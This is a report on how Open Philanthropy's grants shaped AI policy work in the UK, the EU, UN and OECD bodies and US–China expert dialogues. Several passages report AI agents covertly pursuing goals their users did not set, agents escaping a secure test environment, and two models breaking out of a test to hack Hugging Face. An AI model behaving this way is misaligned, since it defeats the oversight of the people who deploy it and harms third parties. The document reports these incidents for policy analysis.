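CLTR's best-known proposal is for the government's technology department to collect reports of AI failures. In a 2024 paper, Shaffer Shane urged the department to begin with the most urgent gap and eventually take in reports from all UK regulators. Without such a system, the department could miss faulty AI in public services, biased models, malicious use and harm from AI companions or AI therapists, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*.

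In September 2025 CLTR argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied too heavily on companies' voluntary promises, as Whittaker summarised in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Others with broader interests were asking for similar things. A month earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank concerned with data and AI in society, had pressed ministers on what powers regulators would have under a planned AI bill (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). If such powers become law, several groups, including CLTR, will have a claim to some of the credit.

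CLTR has also worked with the AI Security Institute. In 2026 it published a study of AI agents that covertly pursue goals their users did not set. According to a Guardian report relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions, the institute paid for the study, and the number of cases rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, to a total of nearly 700. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of agents. A law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, attributed the findings to CLTR and the institute jointly. The institute evidently considers CLTR's researchers competent, since it paid for their work, and that is better evidence of standing than a think tank's own list of meetings. But CLTR now also takes money from a government whose readiness it criticises.

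The government moved closer to CLTR's position in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The protections would cover loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight. Officials were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually handle.

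The measures clearly resemble those in CLTR's papers, but ministers credited no think tank when they described them. Their plan is also narrower than the 2024 proposal. It emphasises cyber security and essential services and does not mention biased models or harmful companions. Recent events could have prompted ministers to propose incident reporting without a think tank's suggestion. Two weeks before the announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had called for countries to "harden and build defenses" after warnings of an extinction-level event, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. That same weekend, Fortune had reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a secure test environment.

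Concern about loss of control has spread well beyond the groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Krasodomski (2026), writing for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House in December 2026, argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, with the United States and China taking part. A year earlier, two CLTR staff made a related argument, that Britain's expertise in the safety of advanced AI gave it influence abroad that it could use more fully, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

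The funder's own plans in Britain are harder to follow. CLTR's grant should last until about August 2027. The Tony Blair Institute's two-year grant ended around November 2026, and there is no published sign of a renewal, though one would be easy to miss because the funder no longer writes grant summaries. ERA was still recruiting in 2026 for a ten-week summer fellowship on AI safety and governance, which C2D3's *ERA* advertised as fully funded without naming a donor.

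## What part did its money play in Brussels and the EU AI Act?

Open Philanthropy's published grants for work on EU policy total about $1 million across three organisations, compared with the millions it gave to established think tanks in London. None was described as paying for lobbying over the text of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The money probably mattered more after politicians agreed on the law, because it trained people who could help carry it out. Open Philanthropy has supplied most of the budget of a Brussels fellowship, and some former fellows now work at the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on the most capable models.

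### How outsiders could affect the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Outside groups could then comment on the draft and try to persuade officials or members of the European Parliament to change it. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks, hired two staff for this and other EU work in 2021. They wrote a position paper on the draft and set up a website about it, according to the institute's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session.

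The original proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the main dispute was over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had each proposed changes, and they spent months trying to agree on a single text with the Commission. In November the French, German and Italian governments objected to the planned rules for general-purpose models, putting the whole law at risk.

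Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister with access to President Macron. He had also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Spain led the governments that wanted to keep the models in the law, and prominent figures such as Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark also campaigned for this.

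Negotiators reached a deal overnight on 8–9 December 2023, after almost six months of talks (Gibson Dunn, *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*, 2023). The deal kept general-purpose models within the Act. Every provider of such a model must meet basic duties, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, manage the risks and track serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which perhaps only one or two models had reached at the time.

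Much of the detail still had to be settled. A code of practice, written with companies, researchers and civil society, would spell out how providers could meet their duties. Outside experts had a direct part in drafting it, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung became one of the vice-chairs.

Funders could also support work on technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, where industry representatives far outnumber people concerned with catastrophic risk. Participating takes expertise and a lot of time, so civil society groups usually need funding to do it. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, takes part with a grant from another funder, described in the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*.

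Enforcing the Act would require technical staff, who were hard to find, at both the Commission's AI Office and national regulators. Writers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, quickly saw this as a chance to have an effect. *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act* argued that these bodies would probably be short of both talent and money, so a knowledgeable person could make a large difference by working for one.

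### Where the law stands in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

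Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and education. It also widens the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

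| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| The new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

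The delay therefore does not affect the part of the law that matters most to Open Philanthropy. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) cites the Commission as saying that providers of the most advanced models must already address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports groups working on AI and rights, saw the Omnibus as a serious retreat. Its *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) blamed this on concern about competitiveness, pressure from the US and heavy lobbying by technology companies.

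The AI Office has started to use its new powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

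Outside groups are still trying to influence this stage. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three nonprofits working on AI safety policy, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties rely largely on the companies' own declarations.

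The EU's capacity is modest but growing. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to an official reply cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. National authorities are further behind. Gao noted that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their main contact point was, though the deadline was the previous August.

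### The published grants

The published grants are only loosely connected to this timeline. Open Philanthropy recommended €390,528 (about $444,000) to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank now called Interface, for data-driven reports on the movement of AI talent and the global microchip supply chain. The exchange rate suggests that it did so around the start of 2022, when the Parliament and the Council were still working on their positions. Such reports could help European officials understand who has the people and hardware to build advanced AI, but they were not proposals for the Act.

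In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $461,069 to Training for Good, which ran the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The money covered two cohorts of a seven-month programme and some of the organisation's running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Training for Good*. The AI Act was already law, so these fellows could affect only the code of practice, the standards and enforcement.

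The smallest grant was $110,000 to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for AI policy research and "science diplomacy" in the EU and Latin America, but did not specify how the money was split between the two regions.

The grants total $1,015,069 at the published exchange rate, less than a tenth of what GovAI has received in its own name. This figure overstates the spending on EU policy, because the chip research was global and the Observatorio also worked in Latin America.

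Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears to have published a grant for EU work to any of these organisations:

- The Future Society
- the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a large Brussels think tank
- Pour Demain
- the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on emerging technology
- the Institute for Law & AI

The funder may still have supported them, since it might not disclose grants to groups trying to change a law. Coefficient Giving also passes some governance proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists, whose payments would not necessarily appear on its lists or those of Good Ventures. A long relationship with a large public programme would be harder to miss, though, and there is no sign of one in Brussels comparable to its support for GovAI.

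Some money also reaches Brussels indirectly. GovAI has spent part of its general support on research about EU rules and on advising EU policymakers. Talos Network, a separate organisation, now runs the fellowship that Training for Good started. The fellowship pays for fellows to spend six months at organisations including The Future Society, CEPS, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. A junior placement costs about €20,000. So Coefficient Giving has probably helped to pay for staff at several think tanks, even though it has published no grants to them.

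Talos Network wrote in a late 2025 fundraising appeal that most of its budget had historically come from Coefficient Giving, through Good Ventures. It planned to spend €2.5 million in 2026. If Coefficient Giving still covered even half of that, its support for Talos in one year would exceed all the published grants combined. The published total is therefore a poor measure of the funder's current spending on European policy, but it is a better measure of the small amount the funder spent before politicians agreed on the Act.

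### Who handled the EU?

Staffing may help explain the short list. Trevor Levin, who had recently joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, covered the EU along with other jurisdictions. In *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (2023), posted under the name tlevin, he described the December 2023 deal and warned readers that he was not an expert on EU policy or politics.

One reader corrected Levin's account of how the Parliament allocates seats and how the Council votes. Levin had written the post quickly and asked for corrections, so the mistake is weak evidence about the quality of his work. He had also spoken with about a dozen people working on European AI policy in the previous couple of months. But it is significant that the employee covering the EU, just as it agreed on the most ambitious AI law in the world, was a newcomer who also covered other places. The post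 doesn't show whether any of his colleagues knew Brussels better.

Levin later described how his view of the Act changed during 2023. In the second quarter he realised it might cover the future systems that worried him most. By the third he thought much of its value would depend on implementation, since the same text could lead either to useful safety requirements or to high costs with little benefit. In November he feared that France and Germany would remove the rules he cared about. He regained most of his optimism after the December deal.

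A commenter called Larks thought the EU AI Act's treatment of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, might determine whether the law was good or did net harm. Reports at the time disagreed about how far it exempted these models. This is an example of the sign uncertainty Muehlhauser had described three years earlier, where it is unclear whether something does more good than harm. Such doubts are a reason to train capable officials rather than campaign for a particular clause.

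Levin similarly encouraged people worried about catastrophic risk to join the standards bodies, the AI Office or national regulators, and linked to a form for anyone with useful skills or contacts. He also questioned the common advice that even Europeans could do more good by working on policy in Washington. When a reader objected that the Act was mostly settled, leaving less to influence, he replied that it delegated many important details.

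Another commenter, Akash, complained that Levin had left out the political campaign to keep general-purpose models in the Act, which had used public letters, newspaper articles and private advocacy. He conceded that the effect of any one campaign was hard to know, but thought it plausible that many people would achieve more through such work than through research. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's grants and the culture it encouraged had steered the field towards too much research and too little advocacy, but admitted that he had not offered compelling evidence for this.

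Levin agreed that ambitious advocacy was neglected, but he doubted that people should have left policy research or work in Brussels for public campaigning. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was "pretty bullish" on advocacy but had needed time to hire staff who understood the opportunities well enough to fund them.

Akash then asked for examples. Writing in a personal capacity, Levin named two Washington-based recipients of Open Philanthropy money for AI policy advocacy, the Institute for Progress and the policy analyst Sam Hammond. He also praised the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society for their work in the EU, but did not say that Open Philanthropy had funded either group's work there. Levin thought the Future of Life Institute's public campaigning, including its letter calling for a pause in AI development, had made policymakers more receptive to The Future Society. He said a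 project he liked could still fall short of Open Philanthropy's standard or suit another donor better. He also said an increasingly hostile environment limited what Open Philanthropy could reveal without harming its partners.

The employee responsible for the EU thought two groups had done valuable work on the Act, but the only advocacy grants he could name were in the United States. His answer supports Akash's complaint as far as Brussels is concerned, although the employee may have known of other grants he could not discuss.

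### What became of the fellows

The fellowship is the only European programme with published results. Each year Talos takes about 50 people through an eight-week reading group and a week of meetings in Brussels, then matches the strongest participants with paid placements. It reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Their employers include the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD and think tanks such as RAND Europe.

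Talos Network counted the jobs itself and published neither a list of the 58 nor a definition of a relevant role. It doesn't say whether someone had to hold the job for a minimum time, or whether its own six-month placements count. The figure of 83 is lower than the "over 100" people in its alumni network, perhaps because it leaves out the latest fellows. Talos's results can't be compared with GovAI's figure of about 60% in longer-term governance jobs a year after its fellowship, because the definitions differ too much.

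A bigger difficulty, as with GovAI's fellowship, is that many of the people Talos selects would have found such work anyway. If half of the 83 would have, the programme added about 17 people to the field, not 58. If 60% would have, it added about eight. Nobody has published an estimate of that share, and Talos has no comparison group.

A fellow who got a job because of Talos may still have changed little, because the employer would usually have hired someone else. A commenter on the appeal asked whether fellows do more to reduce extinction risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got those posts. This is probably the most important question about the programme. Fellows may do more in a technical post that attracts few good applicants at a new regulator, but not in a popular job at a think tank.

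Some evidence suggests that employers value the fellows. Talos says that a 2025 survey of hiring needs by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent, and that many host organisations have taken fellows from every cohort since 2022. But hosts don't pay the full cost of a funded fellow, so taking one is weaker evidence than hiring one with their own money would be.

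Talos's dependence on one American donor, Coefficient Giving, has also limited where its fellows can go. Talos explained that some government institutions and think tanks are sensitive about who pays for outside staff, and that rules can prevent them from accepting people funded entirely by a single US donor. Other funders have begun to help. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000.

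### Criticism of donor influence in Brussels

The most direct criticism came in March 2026, a few months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. He described a contest between the movement's focus on catastrophe and an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and thought the focus on catastrophe was gaining influence over how the EU would regulate companies.

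Other European critics have objected to similar networks elsewhere. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, attacked the role of billionaire-backed AI policy fellows in the Biden and Sunak governments. Some critics are also uneasy about American money more broadly. After an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* called for think tanks to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest.

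Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Commission seems to have replied publicly to Bertuzzi. The closest thing to an official answer came when a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests that the Commission hired people for their skills, but it doesn't address how the staff rank different risks.

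The criticism has some basis. In December 2023 Levin, an Open Philanthropy employee, publicly encouraged people worried about catastrophic risk to work for the AI Office. Open Philanthropy then paid for a fellowship that prepares people for such jobs, and Talos lists the Office among its alumni's employers. Levin and Talos both described their aims openly, so there is no need to infer a hidden plan.

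It is not known how much influence the money bought. Talos doesn't report how many alumni work at the AI Office, and an official can have links to effective altruism without having received Open Philanthropy's money. The Office also needed people with rare expertise, and many of those who had it came from the community that had worried about advanced AI for longest. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that in 2024, more than 100 days after work on setting up the Office began, the Commission had still not appointed a head for the Office's safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

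The Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with loss of control and cyberattacks, so the officials did not invent the focus on catastrophe. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, protested that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, and that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. An official with no connection to effective altruism would also have had good reason to prioritize such incidents.

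Critics who care most about discrimination and surveillance still have a legitimate grievance about the result. The EU is now enforcing its rules on advanced models, while people affected by high-risk systems must wait until at least December 2027 for the protections they were promised. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy or its grantees sought that delay. The European AI & Society Fund, which has every reason to identify those responsible, blamed governments and industry. But a safety unit with more than 40 staff will naturally focus on the dangers its members know best, and philanthropic funding has helped shape what some of them know.

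## What has it funded at the OECD, the UN and other international bodies?

Open Philanthropy published four grants aimed at the UN, the OECD and the World Economic Forum between 2020 and 2024. They total at most $2.6 million, about a sixth of what GovAI has received in its own name. Unlike the European Commission, these bodies can't fine an AI company or restrict its models, so the grants can only work by changing what governments and companies later choose to do.

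More than half of the money went to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that trains diplomats. It advised some of them while they negotiated the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI. Both were running by late 2026, but most of the evidence that the institute helped shape them comes from the institute itself.

### The four grants

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
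|---|---:|---|---|
| 2020 | Up to $50,000 | World Economic Forum | A workshop on AI policy |
| Around 2023 | $770,076 | Longview Philanthropy | Policy development with the OECD |
| April 2024 | $1,461,194 | Simon Institute | General support, over two years |
| July 2024 | $300,000 | Centre for International Governance Innovation | Global AI Risks Initiative |

The total excludes Carnegie's research on international governance and $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum (Open Philanthropy, *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*), because both belong with the funder's work on China.

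The World Economic Forum, which brings together business leaders and politicians, hosted its workshop through a group called the Global AI Council. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley helped to develop it. According to Open Philanthropy, participants would work on policy recommendations that could lead to economic prosperity, as part of a series on productivity and human wellbeing. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under risks from advanced AI but didn't mention catastrophe in its description. Forum staff reviewed the text before publication, which may partly explain its optimistic tone. The workshop could have influenced policy if well-placed participants promoted its ideas in their own countries, but Open Philanthropy didn't name any government that planned to consider them.

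The OECD project was much closer to Open Philanthropy's main concern, existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy gave Longview, a philanthropic adviser in London, €720,000 to work with the OECD on policies that could reduce this risk. The grant page has no date, but the award appears next to one from 2023 in the funder's list. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, and its staff write policy advice and non-binding standards for them, including a set of AI principles. Officials would presumably take a proposal more seriously from the OECD than from a think tank with a known position on extinction. The grant page has no information on which OECD committee would receive the work or what the project would publish.

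The Canadian grant is just as hard to trace. The Global AI Risks Initiative, led by Duncan Cass-Beggs, promotes international cooperation on global-scale risks from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*. The description doesn't specify which negotiations or institutions the initiative hoped to influence.

The Simon Institute's grant appears in both Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' lists, with different descriptions. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance — General Support* describes a think tank that works on global catastrophic risks and "agency for present and future generations". Good Ventures says the institute fosters cooperation on governing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Both list the same amount and two-year term, so this is almost certainly one grant with an updated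 description, and adding up the two lists would count it twice.

There is no published sign that the funder renewed any of the four grants. The Simon Institute's two years ended around April 2026, and a renewal without a published summary would be easy to miss. The largest later award with an international element went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that also works on standards and computing power. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years, more than four times the total of the four grants, but the share for international work is unknown.

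### Why not give the money to the UN or the OECD directly?

Some foundations give to the UN. The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, set up in 2023 to pay for joint projects on digital technology, lists twelve donors in *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Nine are governments, and the other three include the Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are not on the list.

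The funder has never explained why it used other organisations instead. One likely reason is that a think tank can concentrate on the risks its donor cares about, while a UN secretariat has to serve every member state. The Digital Cooperation Fund also covers digital identity, payments and open-source software. Outside organisations can join its projects, but they must bring their own money and get no say in decisions about them. A group like the Simon Institute would therefore need a private donor even if it worked closely with the UN.

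Direct gifts can also draw a donor into disputes between UN agencies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that as donations shrink, agencies fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own. He adds that governments broadly agreed that the scientific panel needed protection from large technology companies. A large gift from a fortune made at Facebook might have embarrassed the panel more than it helped.

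Staff time probably mattered too in the OECD's case. Longview provides grantmaking services to donors, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)*. Longview could give the project attention that Muehlhauser's overstretched team could not.

But Longview, which OECD staff were working with, relied heavily on the same donor as the project. The 2023 grant gave Longview £900,000 for running costs, and Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists another $16 million of general support in October 2024. Longview's involvement is therefore poor evidence that a second funder had independently judged the project worthwhile.

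### The Simon Institute and the UN negotiations

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance opened in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks, and narrowed its work to AI in 2023. It preferred working with officials to campaigning in public. One of its staff wrote, in the discussion under *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, that people working inside policy networks seemed more likely to succeed than outside advocates. That may well be right, but other people have little to assess when advice is given in private.

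In 2023 the institute began to focus on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members were preparing. In the Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, it made four main requests:

- scholarships and other help to build AI expertise in poorer countries
- a forum where countries could coordinate the auditing of AI systems, modelled on one at the International Atomic Energy Agency
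- public sharing of reports about AI incidents
- compatible safety standards

It didn't ask for a scientific panel or an annual dialogue. An advisory body that the UN secretary-general created in 2023 proposed both, according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025).

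*Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (Schmidt, 2024), which summarises the institute's seven-page response, notes that by April 2024 the UN's first draft of the Compact already suggested four new bodies or mechanisms. Open Philanthropy made its grant that month, too late to have prompted the draft. The grant could still have helped the institute influence the last five months of talks before governments adopted the Compact in September 2024.

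It could also have affected a second negotiation. The Compact committed governments to creating the panel and the dialogue but left the details open. Costa Rica and Spain led talks on those details from January 2025. Organisations had until 21 February to submit written proposals, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. A first draft followed in March, then four revisions by mid-July. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August.

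Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a directory entry that reads as if the institute had written it, gives the fullest description of the institute's work during this period. It mentions a report on how to structure the two bodies, as well as workshops for the people negotiating them. The institute also gave three briefings for national delegations in Geneva, taught courses in English and French for delegations in New York, demonstrated what AI systems could do, and advised some policymakers privately. An event notice, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, praises the institute's "neutral facilitation" of UN talks and says that diplomats respect it, but quotes none of them.

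The training very likely took place, since dozens of diplomats could contradict a false claim. But no public source identifies a country that changed its position, or a clause that changed, because of the institute. Calling the institute neutral is also generous, because it was recommending its own designs to governments while it trained their negotiators.

The final text is only weak evidence that the institute had much influence. In its response to the Compact, the institute had wanted the UN to distinguish advanced AI from narrower systems and to agree on red lines, or thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) does neither. The resolution excludes military AI and bars the panel's reports from prescribing policy. It makes safe and trustworthy AI one of seven topics for a dialogue whose main aims are sustainable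 development and narrower digital divides. It does support AI training for developing countries, which the institute had requested in 2023, but those countries had good reason to demand it themselves.

The institute may have asked for different things in 2025, and some of its advice may have been about avoiding bad designs. A researcher could compare its written proposals with each draft to see whether any of its wording survived.

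Even a close match would not settle the question, because many others were lobbying. ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) is a joint letter from organisations that had also worked on the Compact. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out a rival design from the Oxford initiative that Open Philanthropy had begun to fund that March. The Digital Cooperation Fund also claims some credit, for keeping experts and governments engaged between the Compact and the resolution.

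The institute probably helped small delegations without an AI specialist the most, by helping them understand what they were negotiating. That was worthwhile, but a much smaller achievement than creating the panel.

### What the UN had produced by late 2026

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from AI science and security to jobs, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

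The danger that most concerns Open Philanthropy has been raised on a UN platform, though the resolution doesn't mention it. Bengio had already been warning about it for years, so he didn't need a Geneva think tank to persuade him.

The panel's breadth may limit how deeply it can examine that danger. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a separate, faster assessment of advanced AI. Oweke also questions whether the panel can stay independent of the industry when four of its members work mainly for large US technology companies. The resolution left the panel's working methods vague because governments could not agree on them. But the panel reports every year, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment.

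The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. More than 4,200 people came from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Participants agreed on little. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights, but the statements from Japan and from the main group of developing countries, joined by China, did not mention human rights. The statements also offered little on how to stop AI from threatening peace or security. Wider access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments, but it is far from Open Philanthropy's priorities.

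The dialogue's co-chairs published a summary in September, and the panel has started issuing short briefs on particular topics, but none of this binds governments or companies. In the summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

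Before and around the second dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the new co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will have the harder task of trying to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Their work will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

### Small grants beside small budgets

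The four grants are tiny compared with the total budgets of the UN and the OECD, but the UN spends little on AI governance. By March 2026, the Digital Cooperation Fund had attracted $8.6 million in commitments across all its subjects. The Simon Institute's grant equals about 17% of that.

The resolution told the secretary-general to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", so neither received new money from the UN's regular budget. It invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and required them to be public. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* warned that both bodies would need predictable funding at a time when the UN was already planning to move staff to cheaper cities. The Digital Cooperation Fund has been seeking donations even for the travel costs of participants from developing countries.

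In these conditions, a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a noticeable share of the expert help that delegations receive. It would make little difference to how many people they hear from, since the first dialogue alone attracted more than 1,500 written submissions (UN, 2026). The institute's advantage over the other contributors, if it has one, is that it has worked with the same delegations since 2021. Its published grant will have ended about seventeen months before governments review the panel and the dialogue in September 2027.

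## What has it paid for in US–China dialogue and research on China?

Open Philanthropy's published grants concerning China paid for unofficial dialogue and research. In the dialogue, scientists and policy experts from China and the West meet to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The research covers China and its AI policy and is done mostly at American think tanks.

Open Philanthropy's funding for US–China dialogue consists of two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which runs a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It probably spent more on research on China, but most of that money came in grants that also covered other subjects. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Unofficial talks seem to have helped prepare earlier agreements between the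 two countries, but no public source links the 2026 agreements to the meetings that Open Philanthropy funded.

### How the dialogues work

The Safe AI Forum mainly runs what diplomats call "track two" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, rather than "track one" talks between governments. The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum. It operated within FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, until the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

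The grants probably date from 2024, because they appear next to the Simon Institute's in the funder's list. If so, they helped continue a series that had already begun. Open Philanthropy described them only as support for the Forum's work on AI policy. The Forum also employs policy researchers, so the dialogues may not have received all the money.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, scientists spent the first day presenting their research plans, discussing possible regulation and agreeing on a joint statement. On the second day, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' account in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The public record includes the statement and its signatories but not the discussion behind them.

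The signatories include officials and company staff as well as scientists. Chinese signatories have included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and staff of ByteDance, the AI company Zhipu and a government-linked research academy. Western signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Some people from the other areas where Open Philanthropy makes grants have also signed. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin initiative signed three statements, an OECD official signed the first, and the chair of the European standards committee on AI signed the third.

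| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency plans, stronger safety guarantees, and research on how to verify them |
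| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing and monitoring, and limits on AI behaviour that an international body could help to verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement is the most specific. It warned that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and wanted these rules to be legally binding rather than voluntary. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text.

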